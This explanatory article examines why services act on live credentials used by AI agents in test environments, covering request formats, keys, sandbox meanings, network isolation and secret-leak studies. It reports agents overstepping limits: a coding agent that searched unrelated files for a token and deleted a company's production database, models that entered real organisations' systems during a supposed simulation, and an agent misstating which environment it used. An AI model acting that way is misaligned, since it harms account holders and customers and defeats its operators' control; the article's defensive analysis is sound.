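# AI agents with live payment and cloud credentials: why services treat requests from a test environment as real

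## Keys, agents and test environments

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or other companies' software interfaces, to carry out a task over many steps. Much of this work requires credentials, such as a key to a payment processor or a login to a cloud provider. Before relying on agents, developers test them, usually on machines separate from production, which is the real systems, accounts and data on which actions have lasting effects. If a production credential ends up in the test environment, the agent's actions during the test can have those effects too.

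Suppose a small online shop wants to test whether an agent can handle its billing. An engineer starts the agent in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and writes in its instructions that this is a test and the customers are invented. She also gives it the key that the shop's website uses to take payments, because she has it at hand. The agent lists the customers, picks one with an unpaid invoice, and sends the payment processor a request to charge the saved card $40. The key is valid, so the processor charges a real customer who knows nothing about the test.

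The agent followed its instructions, and nobody broke into any system. The word "test" appeared in those instructions, and perhaps in the container's name, but it never reached the processor.

### What a request contains

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs and the responses it returns. The shop's staff can issue a refund on the processor's website, and its software can do the same by sending a request to the processor's API. Most web APIs use HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages.

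An HTTP request is a short piece of text. *Request Format*, a textbook chapter from Kansas State University, describes its layout. The first line holds the method (a verb such as GET for fetching something or POST for submitting data) and the address. Next come the headers, which are lines with details about the request, and after a blank line there may be a body with the data. For the $40 charge, the method is POST, the address is where the processor takes charges, the body holds the amount, the currency and the customer's number, and one header holds the key.

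HTTP has no standard field for the reason someone sent a request. An engineer could add a header that reads "test", but it would have no effect unless the payment processor's software checked for it. Each request is also self-contained, as http.dev's *HTTP Request* explains, and the server doesn't connect it to earlier ones from the same client unless a cookie or token links them. Companies can, however, keep logs and compare a request with an account's history. Stripe, a large payment processor, lets a program work on only one object per request, according to its *API Reference*. An agent that charges fifty customers therefore sends fifty requests, each in the same form as a request for a real sale.

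### What the key does

An API key is a secret string that a program sends, or signs with, to show a service which account it acts for. The account holder is the person or organisation to whom the service issued the key. Anyone who has the string can send it (security engineers call this a bearer credential), so Stripe slightly overstates what the key proves when it describes it as a way of verifying that a request comes from the account holder.

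The key also determines how much of the account a request can access. Stripe's *API keys* lists several types. A publishable key can identify the account and package card details but can't create a charge, so it can appear in the code of a public web page. A secret key has unrestricted permissions on every Stripe API. A restricted key allows only the actions the account holder picked, and an organisation key works across several accounts. If a request carries no valid key, Stripe returns an error.

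A Stripe key also determines whether a request is real. A test key acts only on Stripe's simulated version of the account, while a live key, like the one the engineer in the shop had, acts on actual money.

### How an agent sends a request

A language model produces text, so another program has to turn that text into a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured block, such as the name `charge_customer` with a customer number and an amount. The developer's program reads the block, builds the HTTP request, attaches the key, sends the request, and returns the payment processor's response to the model as text. The model then produces its next output, and the loop repeats until an output contains no tool calls.

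In this arrangement, the model receives the tool's description and results but never its code, so the key can stay hidden from it. A developer could swap a test key for a live one inside `charge_customer` without changing the description the model receives.

Many agents have a more general tool, a command line, which lets the model write the whole request itself. The key then has to be somewhere the agent's commands can read. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that code an agent generates can reach whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers. That includes a key nobody meant to give it. The agent does at least see the key this way, and a Stripe key would show whether it is live or test, because the two kinds begin with different prefixes. The processor receives much the same request in both cases.

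### Three things called a sandbox

"Sandbox" has at least three meanings here, and two of them have nearly the same definition. The engineer would probably have said that her agent was running "in a sandbox", which would have told us very little about where it was running. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines sandboxes as "isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour", meaning places where an agent's commands run. Stripe's *Sandboxes* defines a sandbox as "an isolated test environment", meaning a simulated version of Stripe.

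The sandbox is an isolated machine meant to limit the damage an agent's commands can do. Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so that the model's code runs there, away from sensitive systems.

A service's own test mode runs on the service's side of the connection. In a Stripe sandbox, API calls return simulated customers, payments and refunds. Real cards don't work, and the card networks process nothing, so no money moves. A product created in the sandbox can't be part of a live payment. The sandbox doesn't reproduce everything, since Stripe's identity checks verify nothing there and businesses can't test one of its pricing plans. Polar, another payments company, runs its test version on a dedicated server with its own web address. According to Polar's *Sandbox Environment*, the company found it safer to keep live data separate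 because money is involved.

People also use "sandbox" or "simulation" for a fictional scenario written into an agent's prompt, with an invented company, invented customers and an assurance that none of it is real. This kind of sandbox exists only as text, and the text can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. The models, including Claude Mythos 5, got into the real systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise for most of the time.

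Each of these can be present without the others. In the table below, the agent runs on a machine that can reach the internet and sends a request to charge a card.

| Set-up | Isolated machine | Service's test mode | Fictional scenario | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, live key, plain instructions | Yes | No | No | Charges the card |
| Engineer's own laptop, test key, plain instructions | No | Yes | No | Simulates the charge |
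| Engineer's own laptop, live key, prompt about an invented shop | No | No | Yes | Charges the card |
| Container, live key, prompt about invented customers (the shop's test) | Yes | No | Yes | Charges the card |

Only the service's test mode changes the last column. The agent running without a sandbox on someone's laptop is therefore the only one that can't harm the customer, though it could still damage the laptop. Each test mode covers only one service, so the same agent might hold a test key for payments and a live key for a cloud provider.

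The container could still have saved the customer's $40 by blocking the outgoing request. Most containers don't block outgoing requests unless someone configures them to.

### Isolation has two directions

A container protects the host, the computer it runs on, by separating the agent's files and processes from the host's own. Network traffic needs its own controls, which can block incoming connections, outgoing connections, or both. UK AISI's toolkit therefore classifies host isolation and network isolation separately, with a further scale for which tools the model may use.

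Docker is a widely used program for running containers. Its default type of network blocks access from outside the host but lets containers reach the outside, according to Docker's *Bridge network driver*. Their outgoing traffic carries the host's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, so a computer elsewhere can't tell from the address that a container is involved. Software in a container sees an address, a gateway and a few other details, but has no information about what kind of network it is on, according to Docker's *Networking overview*. An agent therefore can't tell from its network connection that it is in a test environment.

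Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, isolates incoming and outgoing connections separately, and by default it isolates neither (*Network Policies*). A policy that refuses every incoming connection doesn't restrict outgoing ones, so an agent in a test environment that outsiders can't reach can still send a payment request.

Operators can block outgoing traffic, and some software does so by default. Inspect, for example, generates a Docker set-up with the network switched off if a researcher supplies no network configuration. But UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a custom configuration replaces the generated one instead of adding to it. A researcher who writes one just to raise a memory limit therefore restores Docker's default of outbound internet access, unless she also includes the line that switches the network off.

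The line applies only to processes inside the container. The code of custom tools runs outside it, in the evaluation program, and passes work into the container only where its author wrote it to do so. A `charge_customer` tool like the one described earlier could therefore reach the payment processor during a test, even if a researcher has confirmed that the container has no network access.

Coding agents ship with different defaults. OpenAI's Codex runs with network access off by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this setting as separate from the limits on which files the agent may change. Anthropic's Claude Code has a sandbox that is off by default. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox is on, the list of internet domains that commands may reach starts out empty, but commands can still read nearly everything on the computer, including credential files. The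 sandbox applies only to shell commands, not to the agent's built-in file and web tools.

Anthropic argues elsewhere that effective sandboxing must limit access to both files and the network, because an agent hijacked by an attacker could otherwise read a secret file and send it to the attacker. The shop's accident involved no attacker, but it also depended on the agent having a key it could use and access to the outside network.

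A filter on outgoing traffic cannot always block live requests while allowing test ones. Stripe uses the same address for both, and only the key differs. Claude Code's filter checks the hostname and by default does not read the encrypted contents, so a rule that lets the agent reach Stripe for tests also lets live requests through. With a provider like Polar, whose test server has a separate address, an operator could allow that address and block the live one.

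### Who is able to know

If the machine doesn't stop the request, the service, the agent or the account holder has to recognise it as a test. The service has the request, the key and its own records of the account. The agent has its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and whatever results come back. The account holder should be best placed to recognise the test, since someone there presumably set it up, but in a larger company that person may not have created the key or may not know what it gives access to.

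In Anthropic's incidents, the models had false information about where they were, and Anthropic and its testing partner did not know about the open connection until a review of past runs found it. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything. These were break-ins, not payments with a valid key, so the comparison is loose, but a valid key would if anything give a service less to notice.

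In its guidance on managing keys, Stripe leaves it to the account holder to make sure that developers don't use live keys where a sandbox key would do.

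## How live keys come within an agent's reach

A live key can reach an agent without anyone deciding that it should. Someone may give the agent the key for its task, as the engineer in the shop did. The agent may also inherit a key from the computer it runs on, or find one in a file, a log or a web page. A key that was harmless when issued can also gain powers later.

### Keys issued for the task

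The shop's engineer knew that her agent had a key, even if she hadn't thought about everything the key could do. Developers often hand over keys less visibly, by writing them into the configuration file that connects an agent to its tools. Many agents use a standard for these connections called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an MCP configuration file can hold a key for each tool.

For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets such as keys, searched public code on GitHub. It found 24,008 different secrets in files from 2025 related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it checked. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP tools, which show developers how to put keys directly in these files.

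The search covered only published files, so it doesn't show how many agents get live keys from private ones. GitGuardian also can't check some kinds of secret, so more than 8.8% may have worked.

### Keys inherited from the machine

Many programs get their keys from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. By default, a program passes its variables on to any program it starts. If a developer has set a key in her terminal and launches an agent from there, the agent's commands will usually have the key too.

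For Gemini, its family of AI models, Google recommends that developers add the key to a settings file that the terminal loads. Google's code libraries then find the key automatically. An agent could write a short script that calls Gemini and charges the developer's account, even though the key appears nowhere in the script or the agent's instructions. Keeping the key out of code makes developers less likely to publish it by accident, but loading it in the terminal makes it available to nearly everything they run.

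The best evidence on how many secrets a developer's machine holds comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and stole secrets from the machines that installed it. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held over 100. The machines aren't a random sample, and 59% were servers that build and test software automatically, but agents run on such servers as well as on laptops.

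Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including terminal settings, build outputs and tool caches. An engineer who deletes a live key from the project folder before a test may still leave several copies that the agent can read.

Python developers faced a similar attack in 2026, described in an *Incident Report* from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Attackers used a stolen token to publish altered versions of two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. When someone installed one, hidden code collected credentials from the machine and sent them to the attackers. Any PyPI or GitHub tokens among them could let the attackers alter more packages, which would collect more tokens.

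People and automated systems downloaded the altered LiteLLM versions over 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them, about two and a half hours after the first upload. The number of victims is probably lower, because one machine can download a package many times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, which left little time to warn users. An agent that installs packages can trigger the code in an altered version just as a person can.

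Attackers have also tried to steal payment keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious NuGet Package Targets Stripe Developers* describes an imitation of Stripe's library for Microsoft's .NET, which contained mostly genuine Stripe code and a few changes that copied the developer's key. The attackers' database held only a test entry, so the package seems not to have stolen anyone's key.

### Keys found in files, logs and web pages

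On 24 April 2026, an agent used a key it had found to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It then searched unrelated files and found the key, a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway later recovered the data.

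GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, though some may not work. Its software looks for known formats, such as the prefixes some companies use, and relies on machine learning to recognise passwords and other secrets with no fixed format.

Private code seems to contain secrets more often than public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, which store a project's code and its history, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers are probably less careful when they don't expect outsiders to look, and companies' coding agents do much of their work in private repositories. Of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies, 28% came entirely from outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, which companies also connect to agents.

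GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Companies put off replacing a key because doing so can break every system that uses it.

Agents also help create these leaks. According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that listed Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than a monthly peak of 3.1%. The fall during the year is probably more reliable than the exact rates. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long, so each had more room for a secret, and a person still decided what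 to publish.

Logs can expose a key that a developer kept in a tool's code to hide it from the model. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) identified 520 skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) with 1,708 security issues between them, and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to debug logging. To check that a skill works, a developer may have it print its settings, including the key. The agent's software then passes everything the skill prints to the model, so the model receives the key.

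An agent can pick up a working key by opening a web page. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites, as loaded by a browser in September 2025, for strings that looked like keys. For 14 services, they tested whether the keys worked by sending requests that changed nothing. They confirmed 1,748 working keys, including 277 for Stripe and 283 for Amazon's cloud service. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. After the researchers contacted the owners, about half of the keys disappeared from the sites within two weeks.

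The count by Demir and colleagues is a lower bound, as they note, because they checked only one page per site and 14 services. Of roughly two million strings that looked like keys for these services, fewer than one in a thousand worked. Most of the rest weren't keys at all, so a count of untested strings can be far too high.

*50,000 Stripe Secrets Leaked in Public Code* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Ransomnews found over 50,000 different Stripe keys in public code, build logs and misconfigured web servers. They also found over 3,000 servers that exposed Stripe-related text, and about 12% of these, or around 360, had keys that worked. The 50,000 figure calls for caution because Hall (2026), who reviewed the reports a few days later in *Stripe API Key Exposure*, couldn't find a published dataset or method behind it. SC Media's *Over 50,000 Stripe API keys exposed, highlighting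 fraud risks* repeats the total but relies on Paganini's article.

It is also unclear what Ransomnews tested. Paganini writes that the team tried a sample of the keys and found many still active. Hall writes that Ransomnews used none of the keys in a dataset from 659 merchants, but that dataset may have been separate work. Until someone publishes Ransomnews's method, the 277 keys that Demir and colleagues confirmed are much better evidence, although they come from a narrower search.

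These studies count keys that an agent could find, but they don't measure how often agents find or use them.

### Keys that gained powers later

Google used the same key format for two different purposes. For Google Maps and Firebase (a set of services for building apps), a key mainly identified the project to bill. Google told developers that these keys weren't secret, and in its Maps instructions it told them to paste the key into the public code of a web page. For Gemini, a key gives access to paid AI models and to files the account holder has uploaded.

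When someone enabled Gemini in an existing project, the project's unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, including any that had been on a public website for years. Google didn't notify the developers.

In February 2026, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, disclosed that it had found 2,863 working Google keys that also gave access to Gemini. The company found them by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. One key had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023, before Gemini's API existed. Google first replied that this access was intended behaviour, but reclassified the problem as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own sites.

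The true number of affected keys was probably higher. Common Crawl stores pages without running their code, and Demir and colleagues argue that searches of such archives miss most of the keys that a page loads when its code runs.

An agent could gain access in the same way. If a developer gave an agent a Maps key to test a store locator, and a colleague later switched on Gemini in the key's project, the agent could run up AI charges with the key it already had. A security review at the start of the test would have found nothing wrong with the key.

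Google has since changed which keys Gemini accepts. On 7 May 2026 it began to block long-dormant unrestricted keys, and on 19 June, according to Google's announcement, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted keys. New keys from Google AI Studio belong to a service account (an identity for a program) and work only for Gemini by default. Google scheduled the end of all older standard keys for September 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) concludes that the changes fix the core problem, because switching on Gemini no longer turns a Maps key into a Gemini key. Other services could still have the same problem if a key's powers depend on settings that someone can change later.

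### Having a key and having permission to use it

The PocketOS agent had a token that could delete the production database, but nobody had given the agent permission to delete it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company created the token only to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token had authority over everything else, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

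The token allowed far more than its owner intended, and the agent used it for a purpose the owner had never considered. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab describes how the company's API had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is a request that changes something). The API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script. Railway has since changed the API so that deletions take 48 hours to become final.

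The PocketOS case is fairly easy to judge because the agent searched files unrelated to its task. It is harder to judge an agent that finds a key in a file it was told to read.

Suppose the shop's engineer asks her agent to read the setup notes in the shop's code and list the steps for issuing a refund. A former colleague left a live Stripe key in the notes, next to an example command. The agent did nothing wrong by seeing the key, since she told it to read the file. But her permission to read the notes doesn't cover running the command, which would refund a real payment.

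Now suppose she asks the agent to check that the steps work. That requires some request to Stripe, and developers often expect an agent to use the keys in a project without naming each one, so one could reasonably argue that she has given implicit permission. But she may not know that the key is in the notes, or that it is live. A test key would be enough to check the steps, and the agent can tell from the prefix that this isn't one. I think the agent should stop and ask for a test key, since a short delay does much less harm than a refund that the shop may have to recover from a customer.

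The notes might even say "use this key for testing". That would suggest somebody once approved this use, but the agent can't tell from the file who wrote the line, whether they had the authority to approve it, or whether the key was still a test key at the time. The engineer could settle this by telling the agent which key to use and for what.

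## What a valid key proves to the service that receives it

A valid key proves that the sender has a secret belonging to a particular account. The payment processor can look up what that key allows, but the check doesn't establish who is using it or why. An engineer can tell her agent which key to use and for what, but the processor receives only the request and the key.

Services check keys in two main ways. Some, like Stripe, have the program send the secret itself. Others, like Amazon's cloud service, have it send a signature that only someone with the secret could compute.

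### Bearer keys

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The account holder approves the access, and the program receives a token, which it sends with each request. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specify how this works for bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The check has four steps:

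1. The service reads the token, usually from the request's Authorization header.
2. It checks that the token is genuine and still valid. Some tokens contain the details of the access, with a signature to prevent changes. Others are references that the service looks up in its records.
3. It compares the token's scope, meaning the actions it permits, with the action in the request.
4. If the scope covers the action, the service carries out the request.

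The standard defines three error codes for failed requests, and none of them covers a request sent for the wrong reason. They are for badly formed requests, invalid tokens (expired ones, for example), and tokens whose scope is too narrow.

Jones and Hardt also recommend that tokens last an hour or less and specify which server they are for. With a one-hour limit, a token left in a log soon stops working, but the limit wouldn't help if a developer gave an agent a fresh token at the start of a test. Specifying the server prevents someone from using the token on a different service, but doesn't restrict who can send the token.

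A Stripe secret key works like a bearer token, although programs usually send it in an older format. According to Stripe's *Authentication*, the key goes in the username field of HTTP's basic login scheme, and the password stays empty. Stripe rejects requests over unencrypted connections, so an eavesdropper can't copy the key in transit. This doesn't stop an agent that already has the key, because the agent can use an encrypted connection.

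### Signed requests

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a method called Signature Version 4, in which the secret never leaves the sender's machine. The program that sends the request does the following:

1. It writes out the request in a fixed layout, with the method, the path, any query, the chosen headers and a hash of the body. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code.
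2. It hashes this layout and adds the time, the AWS region and the name of the AWS service. The result is the text to sign.
3. It derives a signing key from the secret.
4. It uses the signing key to compute a signature of the text, and puts the signature in a header along with an ID that tells AWS which secret to check against.

Steps 3 and 4 use HMAC, a type of hash that takes a key as well as a text:

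```
key 1       = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
key 2       = HMAC(key 1, region)
key 3       = HMAC(key 2, service)
signing key = HMAC(key 3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, text to sign)
```

AWS then repeats the calculation on the request it received. If the two signatures match and the account's permissions allow the action, AWS processes the request. In most cases, it rejects a request that arrives more than five minutes after its timestamp.

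A matching signature proves more than a bearer key does. It shows that the sender had the secret, that nobody changed the signed parts on the way, and that the request is recent. Someone who intercepted the request couldn't work out the secret from it and would have only a few minutes to send it again. But an agent with the secret can sign a request as well as the shop's server can. It doesn't need to know how, because Amazon's command-line tool signs requests automatically with whatever key it has.

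The region in the signature is the part of Amazon's network that the request is for, not the sender's location. An agent on a laptop in Berlin can sign a request for a data centre in Virginia. AWS also advises developers to leave the user-agent header, which names the sending software, out of the signature because systems along the way may change it. If developers follow this advice, the signature doesn't protect the header most likely to describe the sender.

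If the engineer signed a "test" header, AWS could confirm that nobody had altered it, but would still process the request as usual.

### The same refund from two machines

Suppose the shop owes a customer a full refund of $40. Either the shop's server or the agent in its container could send the request to Stripe with the same live key.

| Part of the request | From the shop's server | From the agent's container | Same? |
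|---|---|---|---|
| Method and address | POST to Stripe's refunds address | POST to Stripe's refunds address | Yes |
| Key | The shop's live key | The shop's live key | Yes |
| Payment | The payment's ID | The payment's ID | Yes |
| Amount | $40 | $40 | Yes |
| Reason | Requested by customer | Requested by customer | Yes |
| Sending software | Usually Stripe's code library | The same library or a command-line tool | Perhaps |
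| Network address | The server's | That of the computer running the container | Perhaps |
| Time | When the server sends it | When the agent sends it | No |

After checking the key, Stripe compares the request with its own records and returns an error if the payment's ID is invalid or the shop has already refunded the payment. If both machines sent the request, the first to arrive would succeed and the second would fail, regardless of which machine sent which.

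The closest thing to a field for the request's purpose is the optional refund reason, for which Stripe accepts only three values: duplicate, fraudulent and requested by customer. None of them means "test". If an agent chose "fraudulent" while trying out the options, Stripe would also add the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

A refund can also carry metadata, extra information the account holder attaches to it. The engineer could write "test" there, and Stripe would store the word alongside a real refund.

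The sending software and the network address may give Stripe some evidence about the machine, but both can change for ordinary reasons, such as when the shop moves its website to a new hosting company.

### How a service knows that a request is a test

At Stripe, the key determines whether a request is live or simulated. Users can also switch to a sandbox view of their account on Stripe's website, but Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that this doesn't affect their code. The engineer could therefore be looking at simulated customers in her browser while her agent charges real ones.

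Changes made on a service's website can affect the live account even when the user has switched to a test environment. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so changing a setting in one may change it in the other. Stripe's newer sandboxes keep their settings separate.

Stripe's *Error codes* lists an error for requests that mix test and live data. If the engineer had given her agent the ID of a simulated customer, the live key would have produced this error and nobody would have paid anything. Instead, her agent asked Stripe for a list of customers. Because the key was live, the list contained real customers, and every ID the agent took from it was valid.

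Other processors, like Polar, use a separate web address for tests. PayPal's *REST API URLs* shows a request for the next invoice number whose test and live addresses differ only in the first part. PayPal's test and live credentials also differ, and a reply in a PayPal community thread, *live api call does not work, sandbox call works fine*, explains that neither set works in the other environment. Checkout.com's *API endpoints* page shows that each business gets its own pair of live and test addresses.

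A developer who tries to switch PayPal to live mode by changing only the address or only the credentials gets an error. But developers often set up a test machine by copying the production settings, which would bring over both the live address and the live credentials.

Most cloud services have no simulated version, so companies usually test in a separate cloud account, where the servers and databases are real and cost money. The account is safe to experiment in because it contains nothing that customers depend on. The cloud provider checks requests to it the same way it checks requests to any other account. If an agent in a test environment has a key to the production account, its requests reach production.

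AWS has a narrow exception for EC2, its service for renting virtual servers. Many EC2 requests accept a dry-run option, which makes AWS check whether the sender has permission and report the result without carrying out the action. In effect, the option lets the sender indicate the request's purpose, but an engineer who doesn't realise that a key is live has little reason to include it.

### Why a test card fails and a live key works

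Stripe publishes card numbers for developers to use in tests. If someone enters one on a live checkout page, Stripe declines the payment because it is a test card and says so in the error. A developer who has seen this error might expect Stripe to also catch a live key used in a test.

Stripe reserves certain card numbers for tests, so it can detect a mistake when one of them arrives with a live key. But when an automated test uses a live key to charge a customer's saved card, the key, the customer and the card all belong to live mode. Only the program that sent the request is a test, and Stripe has no record of that program.

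Stripe's services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details, according to Stripe's *Testing*. The shop's engineer broke this rule, but Stripe couldn't have told from her key that she was testing, so it has to rely on account holders to follow the rule.

### The argument in three premises

The reason a service treats a test request as real can be set out as a short argument:

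1. A service acts on the request it receives and on its own records.
2. A test environment that has a live key can send a request that passes every check.
3. Nothing in the service's records marks this use of the key as a test.

So the service performs the action.

A service that receives a request over a network is designed to act on the request's contents and the service's own records. It has nothing else to act on, although its developers can change what requests contain and what the records hold.

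Whether the second premise is true depends on the credential. It is true for any bearer key without further limits, and for signed requests if the signing secret is in the test environment. The account holder can make it false by keeping live keys out of tests or by using a credential that works only from an approved machine.

The third premise is probably the easiest to change, and a test key changes it. When the account holder creates one, Stripe records in advance that everything done with the key is a test. Stripe also lets account holders tag a restricted key as belonging to an AI agent, which can help. The tagged key passes the same checks as any other restricted key, but a person must approve sensitive actions, such as refunds and payouts, before they take effect. The tag shows that the key's user is an agent, but not whether the agent is taking part in a test. It also wouldn't have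 helped the shop, because the engineer gave her agent the website's key.

Requiring every request to state its purpose would help when the sender knows that the request is a test, as the dry-run option does. But most of these accidents happen because somebody has made a mistake about the key or the environment. If a program runs on settings copied from production, those settings would probably include the stated purpose, and the program would label its test requests "production".

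The argument also depends on the service acting immediately on any request that passes its checks. A service could instead wait, or ask a person first. That would be a poor default for payments, since a customer at a checkout needs an answer within seconds. It would be more acceptable for deletions, because few people need a database deleted immediately.

### Fake customers in a live Stripe account

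The argument applies to ordinary automated tests as well as to AI agents. Romain's *We Leaked 1,368 Customers into Our LIVE Stripe Account via E2E Tests* describes a case at a small company that checks websites for accessibility. The company ran end-to-end tests, which use a product from start to finish as a customer would. Each run signed up about 30 invented users, and the company's software created a Stripe customer for each one.

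A few weeks before the company added these tests, somebody fixing a bug had switched the test system to a live key, and nobody had switched it back. Everyone assumed that the tests used a test key. Over six weeks, the tests created 1,368 customers in the live account, which had about 80 real signups. Romain noticed them while looking into something else. Creating a customer on Stripe costs nothing, so no charge or invoice had drawn attention to the problem.

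All three premises held, but the third needs qualifying. Nearly all the invented users had "+e2e", short for "end-to-end", in their email addresses, so Stripe's records did contain evidence of a test, and Romain recognised it immediately. But the label was the company's own convention, and Stripe had no rule for interpreting it. A real person's address could also contain those characters, so a service that guessed from such details would sometimes be wrong.

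The company's software now skips the Stripe request when an email address matches one of its test patterns. It also won't start if it finds a live key on the system that runs the tests. This second check is simple because the software can read both the key's prefix and a setting that identifies the test system. Stripe can't make the same check because it receives the key but not the setting.

Romain's post is the only source for the case, and the company gains some publicity from it. But the story is unflattering and technically plausible, and it doesn't require Stripe to have behaved unusually.

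### A travel app on Replit

In the second case, a user of Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, supplied the production keys deliberately. In a forum post, *Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges*, the user describes building a travel app as a learning project. The agent recommended a data service from Amadeus, a travel technology company, and then suggested moving from Amadeus's test environment to production for better results.

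The user added production keys, partly to find out whether the limited test data was causing the app's problems. The agent then got stuck in a loop of errors. By the time the user understood what was happening, the app had made nearly 90,000 requests to production, most of which had failed. The user estimated the cost at about $2,000. The agent had also often been wrong about which environment it was using.

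To Amadeus, these requests came from a customer using the production access they had signed up for. The user considered the project "just basic testing", but the keys were production keys, so Amadeus had no reason to treat the requests differently from those of a working travel site.

The evidence comes from one anonymous user, who later wrote that no bill had arrived, even though Amadeus's support staff had refused to waive the charges. The post supports the claim that an agent can send a very large number of production requests during a test, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost $2,000.

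Forum members disagreed about who was at fault. One argued that Amadeus should have sent usage alerts, since Replit's agent couldn't know the user's limits. The user replied that Amadeus had moved from a free allowance to paid use without notice, and that there was no obvious way to set a cap. Usage alerts or a spending cap could have reduced the charges even if Amadeus didn't know the project was a test.

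### The PocketOS deletion

Press reports on the PocketOS case, such as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, relied on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. Railway has since confirmed in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that an agent deleted the database with a token it found on a developer's machine. This is good evidence because Railway had little to gain from agreeing with a customer's complaint about its product.

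Crane complained that Railway hadn't warned him how much the token could do, and Railway partly agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, but Railway also offers tokens for one workspace (a team's shared area) or one project, and can limit a project token to a single environment, such as staging.

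The second premise was therefore true only because of the type of token. If the agent had found a token limited to staging, Railway would have refused its request to delete production data.

Railway's records showed which storage volume the agent was trying to delete. But customers sometimes delete production data on purpose, so knowing the target wouldn't have told Railway whether the request was a mistake. Railway didn't have the agent's instructions at PocketOS, which showed that its task concerned only staging.

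Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to make a deletion final when a person deleted a volume through the website, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. The agent's request also made the backups look unavailable, which may be why Crane at first believed that his newest copy was three months old, as heise online reported.

Now that the API has the same delay, the account holder would have two days to notice and undo a similar deletion. All three premises would still hold, and Railway would still accept the request.

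## What a service can infer about where a request came from

Services record more about a request than its key. The shop's payment processor also logs the network address the request came from, the software that sent it, when it arrived, and what else the account did that day. Security teams use these records to find stolen keys, so one could reasonably argue that a service should be able to recognise a test too.

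A service can often detect that a request is unusual for the account, and can sometimes identify the machine or network that sent it. But neither fact establishes that the sender meant the request as a test, because real requests can also be unusual or come from an unfamiliar machine.

### Signals that come with a request

| Signal | What the service can learn | Why it doesn't show the purpose |
|---|---|---|
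| Network address | Whether the account has used it before, and which company holds it | Tests and production often run at the same cloud provider |
| Client software | Usually the name and version of the code library | Engineers test with the library they use in production |
| Connection fingerprint | Which kind of program opened the connection | The same library leaves the same fingerprint in both places |
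| Timing | Whether the account is usually active at that hour | Real scheduled jobs run at night, and engineers run tests during the day |
| Volume | Whether the account is sending more than usual | A sale, a faulty loop and a thief can all cause a rise |
| Sequence of calls | Whether the steps match the account's habits | A good test goes through the same steps as a real purchase |

Public registries record which organisation holds each block of IP addresses, so a service can tell a home connection in Berlin from a cloud data centre in Virginia. Identifying the machine is harder because many machines can share one address, as a container does with its host.

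When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which a service can use as a connection fingerprint. Different programs send different lists, so a service may detect that a request whose header names a web browser actually came from a script. But if the shop's website and the agent both use Stripe's Python library, their fingerprints will probably match.

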